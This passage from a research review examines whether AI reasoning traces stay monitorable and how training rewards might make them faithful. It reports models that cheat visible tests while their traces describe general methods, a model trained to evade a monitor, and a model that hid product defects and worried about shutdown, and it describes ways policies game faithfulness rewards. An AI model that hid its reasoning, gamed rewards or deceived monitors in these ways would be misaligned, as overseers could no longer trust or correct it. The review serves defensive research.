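In its March study, OpenAI measured the first ability, which it calls controllability, with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the model's reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain words. Thirteen models followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often noted in their traces that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the scores only slightly.

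Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, while longer reasoning reduced it. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, controllability fell more than tenfold. OpenAI concluded that this ability was unlikely to be a major threat to monitoring for now. But writing in lowercase is only a stand-in for hiding a bad motive, and some models may have more control than the overall result suggests. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores very high on the test, above all current models. Nobody knew this when it was released because the test did not yet exist.

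Low controllability, meaning that a model can't easily change its reasoning when told to, also offers little protection against the effects of training with a judge. Training changes the model's parameters, so its reasoning traces can shift over thousands of updates even if the model never gains that ability. OpenAI lists direct pressure on the reasoning as a separate way to lose monitorability.

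By November 2026, OpenAI was less optimistic. Its study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability, whereas it fell in the OLMo model. One possible reason is that rewards for mathematics give a model no practice in following instructions about its reasoning, while a broader mix of tasks might. The study also found that models reason better without a written trace when their base model is better at predicting text, and when their architecture is changed in certain ways. It treats both measures as imperfect proxies, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), by a researcher writing as draganover, collects further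 evidence linking text prediction to unwritten reasoning.

The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar view from testing models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to.

These trends weaken the protection that comes from a model needing to write out its reasoning. A model that no longer needs to write any steps can still produce a full derivation when a judge requires one, but the derivation will then present the answer rather than help the model find it. The trends also make it harder to tell how a judge has changed a model's traces. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish a separate indicator for each of five conditions that monitoring depends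 on, so that outsiders can see which one failed first. Even with those indicators, a developer would need a second run without the judge, as in Google's comparison, to separate the effect of grading from the effect of a more capable base model.

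## Can the reward be tied to reasoning the model uses?

A judge that sees only the text gives a recalled answer and a calculated one the same score if their traces match. Some newer rewards also depend on the policy's behaviour, such as how likely it is to give the same answer when half its trace is missing. These rewards can therefore distinguish a trace that the policy needed from an identical one that it added afterwards.

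### Rewarding dependence on the trace

Yu and colleagues turned their two measures into rewards: CIR, which is higher when an answer depends more on its trace, and SR, which is 1 if a verifier model gets the same answer from the trace with and without the question. They added one or the other to the outcome reward:

reward = outcome reward + β × CIR

reward = outcome reward + α × SR

Weights of 1 gave the best results. Cutting each trace at ten points instead of after every token saved computation, as did drawing four attempts per problem instead of eight when using SR.

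Training on one measure generally also raised the other. Final accuracy stayed close to what the outcome reward alone achieved, although it rose more slowly at first with the CIR reward. Traces contained more concrete steps and calculations. On tasks that the policy could almost never solve, neither addition reliably improved accuracy, since neither provides information about the right answer.

A policy could raise its SR by copying the question into its trace, because the verifier would then have the question either way. To check for this, Yu and colleagues also scored the traces with a stricter version of SR, which removes paraphrases of the question as well as the answer. The stricter score rose too, so the policy had not merely learned to copy the question.

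Another weakness of SR as a reward is that it ignores whether the answer is right. With a weight of 1, a wrong answer with a self-contained trace gets the same reward as a right answer with a vague trace.

CIR rewards a policy for committing to its answer late. Suppose a policy's confidence in its answer jumps from 0.1 to 0.95 at one decisive step, and training cuts the trace after each fifth. If the step comes in the second fifth, the CIR is 0.12. If the policy first restates the problem at length and the step comes in the last fifth, the CIR is 0.50. The delay adds more than a third of the reward for a right answer, even though the reasoning hasn't changed. CIR also rises if the policy gets worse at answering without its trace. Padding alone would not explain why SR rose along with CIR, but a developer should still check whether the decisive steps move later during training.

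*Drop the Act* (2026) uses a related measure, which counts every step after the model can first give the correct answer as performative. A policy could score well on both this measure and CIR by stopping as soon as it has an answer, without checking it. *Drop the Act* acknowledges that a short, invalid proof can also score well.

A reward for dependence may also fail to change the reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) tested such a reward on models that choose actions, and it did not improve even the quantity being rewarded. The suggested explanation is that a model can come to depend on having some text in the reasoning section, whatever that text contains. Replacing the reasoning with filler of the same length would show whether the model depends on the content or only on the presence of text. The study also found that repeated runs with the same reward differed more than runs with different rewards,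 so a single successful run is weak evidence.

Most of Yu and colleagues' evidence comes from a 3-billion-parameter model, and measuring how much the answer depends on the reasoning may be harder in stronger models. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports that some measures based on changes in probability become less reliable in well-trained models, whose predictions are already very certain. It relies mainly on gradients instead, which measure how sensitive the answer is to small changes.

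### Starting from expert traces

Reinforcement learning can't strengthen traces that a policy never writes, so Yu and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the policy on good traces before RLVR. They chose eight tasks on which CIR and SR had ended near zero, and had OpenAI's o3-mini explain its solutions as if teaching a student. They fine-tuned the policy on these explanations, without the final answers, and then ran RLVR with the ordinary outcome reward. The table gives approximate scores at the end of training.

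| Expert traces | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without expert traces and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of traces. This fits Rahman and colleagues' finding that a Llama model improved under reinforcement learning only after fine-tuning on written reasoning.

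This method adds no new reward, so it gives the policy nothing new to exploit. But it needs a stronger model that can already solve the task. The expert traces are a kind of after-the-fact explanation, because o3-mini reasons privately before it replies. The smaller policy still came to depend on traces written in this style, perhaps because it had no other way to solve the problems.

Greater dependence does not guarantee correct steps. In Yu and colleagues' example of the improvement, the policy reverses the rows of a grid to get 5 5 8 and 4 6 7. It keeps the last two columns, correctly writes them as 5 8 and 6 7, and then gives the result as 5 5 and 6 7. This may be a misprint, but neither CIR nor SR measures whether one line follows from another.

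### Why soundness needs its own check

For example, a policy might have to simplify 26/65. The correct answer is 2/5, which is also what remains after striking out the sixes. In the table, we assume that a trace has a CIR of 0.5 if the policy used it and 0 if it didn't, and that a perfect judge scores sound reasoning 1 and unsound reasoning 0.

| How the policy reached 2/5 | Answer + CIR | Answer × judge's score | Answer × judge's score × CIR | Same method on 36/63 |
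|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided both numbers by their common factor, 13 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 4/7, which is right |
| Recalled 2/5, then wrote out the division | 1 | 1 | 0 | Nothing to recall |
| Struck out the sixes | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 3/3, which is wrong |

CIR cannot distinguish the division from the blunder, because the answer depends on the trace in both cases, while the judge cannot detect whether the division produced the answer or was added afterwards. Only a reward that combines CIR with the judge's score favours a method that is sound and that the policy actually used.

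Measuring progress towards the correct answer would not help. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes a step's effect on the chance of a correct answer from its effect on the chance of the answer the model actually gave. The two effects are the same for 26/65, because the model's answer is correct and striking out the sixes makes that answer more likely.

Multiplying by CIR has a serious drawback, because an honest and correct trace earns nothing if the policy can simplify 26/65 without writing out its reasoning. A developer could use the product only on problems that the policy can't solve that way, or treat CIR as a warning sign instead of a reward. Nobody appears to have trained a policy on this product, so it is unclear whether the two checks would work together.

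### Informative traces without a judge

Anwar and colleagues rewarded traces for making the policy's output easier to predict than it is from the prompt alone. The measure is conditional mutual information. It needs no judge or labels, because the policy supplies all the probabilities. For attempt *i* in a group of *n*, the reward is

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

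Here *x* is the prompt, *z* is a trace, *o* is an output, |*o*| is the output's length in tokens, and π is the policy's probability of an output. The formula compares how likely the output is after its own trace with how likely it is, on average, after all the traces in the group.

Suppose a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of three others. The average is 0.275, so the reward is log(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If the probability is 0.8 after all four traces, the reward is 0, whether the traces are all vague or all flawless derivations. The reward therefore measures how much more likely the output is after its own trace than on average across the traces, not how good the reasoning is.

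The reward also doesn't depend on what the words mean. A policy that wrote "I will cheat" before every honest program and "I will solve this properly" before every dishonest one could earn as much reward as a truthful policy. To discourage such codes, Anwar and colleagues limited how far training could change the outputs that follow a given trace. They also capped the reward at the 75th percentile of each group, so that training concentrated on the least informative traces.

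An earlier paper, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), used the same measure alongside other rewards to keep traces from getting worse. The new study used it alone to repair three models whose traces had already become less informative.

| Cause of the damage | Measure | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for long reasoning | Readability and completeness, from 0 to 4 | 3.48 | 3.66 |
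| Reward for evading a monitor | Test-cheating programs that a monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Fine-tuning on documents about monitoring | False denials that a monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

In the first model, GPT-OSS-120B, repair recovered just over half of the loss caused by the length penalty and kept 80% of the reduction in length. The third model was another copy of GPT-OSS-120B, playing a customer-service agent. It had learned from the documents to conceal product defects, and they had also described a monitor that might get it shut down. After repair, it denied known defects in 24.5% of cases, down from 55.6%.

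The second model, with 7 billion parameters, is the most relevant to rationalisation because its traces often described a general method while its programs contained the answers to the visible tests. A judge that read only the traces might well have approved of them. After repair, the share of programs that agreed with their traces rose from 6.8% to 78.6%, and CIR rose about sixfold. Cheating fell from 86.3% of programs to 26.6%, and the share that passed the hidden tests rose from 11.2% to 48.6%.

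To find out why, the researchers gave the repaired model's traces to the unrepaired model, which then wrote correct programs 47.6% of the time, compared with 12.0% with its own traces. The unrepaired model could evidently already follow a good plan, and training had taught it to write one. Longer traces do not explain the improvement, since rewarding length alone produced traces of about the same length, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of cheating programs. In the first model, however, rewarding length worked about as well as rewarding mutual information.

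The most obvious way for a model to exploit this reward is to copy its output into the trace. Copies appeared in 34.7% of the repaired programming traces, but deleting them lowered the monitor's catch rate only from 37.4% to 35.6%. The results were less reassuring on 50 science questions, where replacing the whole trace with the final answer gave an average score of 102.7, compared with 100.1 for the original reasoning, a difference well within the margin of error. Adding the answer to the end of the original reasoning scored slightly higher, at 105.1 with one copy and 105.7 with five. The repaired models kept writing substantial reasoning, but the reward gave almost no incentive to write it instead of a bare answer.

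Without the limit on changing outputs, accuracy on the GPQA-Diamond science questions was 27.4% instead of 46.6%, and traces were nearly four times as long.

Anwar and colleagues also trained undamaged 7-billion-parameter models on harmful requests. A monitor used partial traces to predict whether each response would be safe. On one test set, its accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe responses, rose from 63.8% to 74.6%, but CIR did not improve. The traces apparently became better guides to the model's decision without influencing it more, so a reward can make a trace more accurate even if the model still decides before writing it.

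### Warning a reward model

Zhang and colleagues used ConfLens, their detector of early commitment to an answer, to correct existing reward models. They tested two 8-billion-parameter reward models on equal numbers of four kinds of response: right and wrong answers, each reached with or without a shortcut. The shortcuts came from training on prompts with the answer hidden in them. In mathematics, the share of accepted responses that avoided a shortcut was 9.4 percentage points lower than the share with a right answer. In code, it was about 7 points lower.

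The correction requires no training. When ConfLens flags a response, the program adds a sentence to the response saying it is probably inconsistent with the model's internal decision-making. Zhang and colleagues report that this improved the faithfulness of the reward models' preferences by 8.28% while maintaining accuracy. A plain warning worked better than one with a probability, perhaps because reward models make little use of numbers.

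They did not use the corrected scores to train a policy, so the experiment doesn't show whether the correction would still work if a policy were trained on them. A policy could gain by delaying its commitment, as with CIR, or by staying unsure how to begin its answer. ConfLens measures the uncertainty of the first token after the answer marker, so a model that has settled on a number but wavers between starting with a digit and a dollar sign looks undecided. The warning would also unfairly flag an honest policy that solves easy problems at once.

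### Predicting the policy's other answers

A good account of someone's reasons should help a reader to predict what they would do in a slightly different situation. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a training method with the following steps:

- The policy answers a question that contains a cue, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and then answers it again without the cue.
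- A second model, the simulator, reads the first question, trace and answer, and predicts the second answer.
- If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the policy rewrites the trace, stating openly that the cue influenced the answer, until the simulator predicts correctly.
- Training makes traces that led to correct predictions more likely and the others less likely.

On logic questions, a monitor caught 87% of influenced answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. Training a 120-billion-parameter model raised its monitorability score by 31 to 48 points across four sets of questions. This score combines the same two shares as Xiong and colleagues' score. Telling models to be faithful, or to reason for longer, worked much less well.

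One example shows how this aim can conflict with a reward for logic. A user asked whether it was morally unacceptable to have eaten her husband's doughnut, and added that she thought the answer was no. Before training, the model noted her opinion, called the act minor and answered no, without stating that her opinion had influenced the answer. After training, it argued that the act was unacceptable, wrote that it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective", and still answered no. The model answers yes when her opinion is left out of the prompt, so the later trace is a more accurate account of what determined the answer. But a judge that is asked whether the reasoning supports the conclusion should prefer the earlier trace.

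A policy could exploit the method by letting cues sway it more often and admitting it each time. Hase and Potts warn that giving too much weight to traces that correct the simulator's guess can encourage this, so they chose a weight that kept the influence of cues roughly constant. The policy can also make its answers easier to predict without improving its traces. This seems to have happened on two of the four question sets when the questions were altered in more varied ways than removing a cue. On those two sets, the simulator's predictions improved even when it couldn't see the trace.

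With the varied questions, the overall gain was only about 2 points, and there was no gain on a set of general-knowledge questions. In principle, varied questions could expose a memorised answer. If a trace gives a valid method for simplifying 26/65 but the policy then fails on 36/63, the simulator will wrongly predict a correct answer and the trace will lose reward. The experiments covered logic, ethics, law and general knowledge, so they do not show whether this check would work for calculations.

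The method worked poorly for cues against an option, such as a note marking it as incorrect. Hase and Potts trained a 235-billion-parameter model on four such cues, then tested it on new questions with the same cues. Its monitorability score rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option. The model had fitted its training examples perfectly, so training a model to admit a kind of influence does not guarantee that it will do so on new questions.

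### What the measurements cost

The methods differ greatly in how much work they add to training.

| Method | Extra work |
|---|---|
| CIR | Ten forced answers from the policy for each attempt |
| SR | Two replies from a verifier for each attempt |
| Expert traces | A few dozen traces from a stronger model, written once |
| Mutual information | Scoring every output in a group after every trace in the group |
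| ConfLens | One next-token prediction after each reasoning step |
| Counterfactual simulation | A second answer from the policy, several replies from a simulator, and up to ten rewrites of a failed trace |

Yu and colleagues trained on 20,000 problems per task. With four attempts at each problem and two verifier replies per attempt, a single pass through one task's problems needs 160,000 calls to an outside model. The expense prevented them from repeating the SR runs, so the SR results are less certain than the CIR results.

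Mutual information requires no new text, but the number of scores needed grows with the square of the group size, from 64 for a group of eight to 1,024 for a group of 32.

Hase and Potts provide a small counterfactual simulation experiment on a 20-billion-parameter model that takes two and a half hours and costs about $6.25. One run raised the monitorability score from 0.47 to 0.82. In their main comparison, the method that rewrites failed traces reached a score of 78% after two hours, while reinforcement learning without rewriting took more than ten hours and made the traces longer.

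None of these figures includes a judge of soundness, which would add at least one more model call per attempt. A developer could reduce the total by running the compute-heavy checks on a random sample of attempts. RLME stayed stable when its judge was given correct answers for only a tenth of the problems, apparently because the policy could not distinguish those problems from the rest. Random checks might also work for CIR, but a policy that could distinguish the problems it had memorised might still earn more reward by rationalising if the checks were rare or the penalties small.
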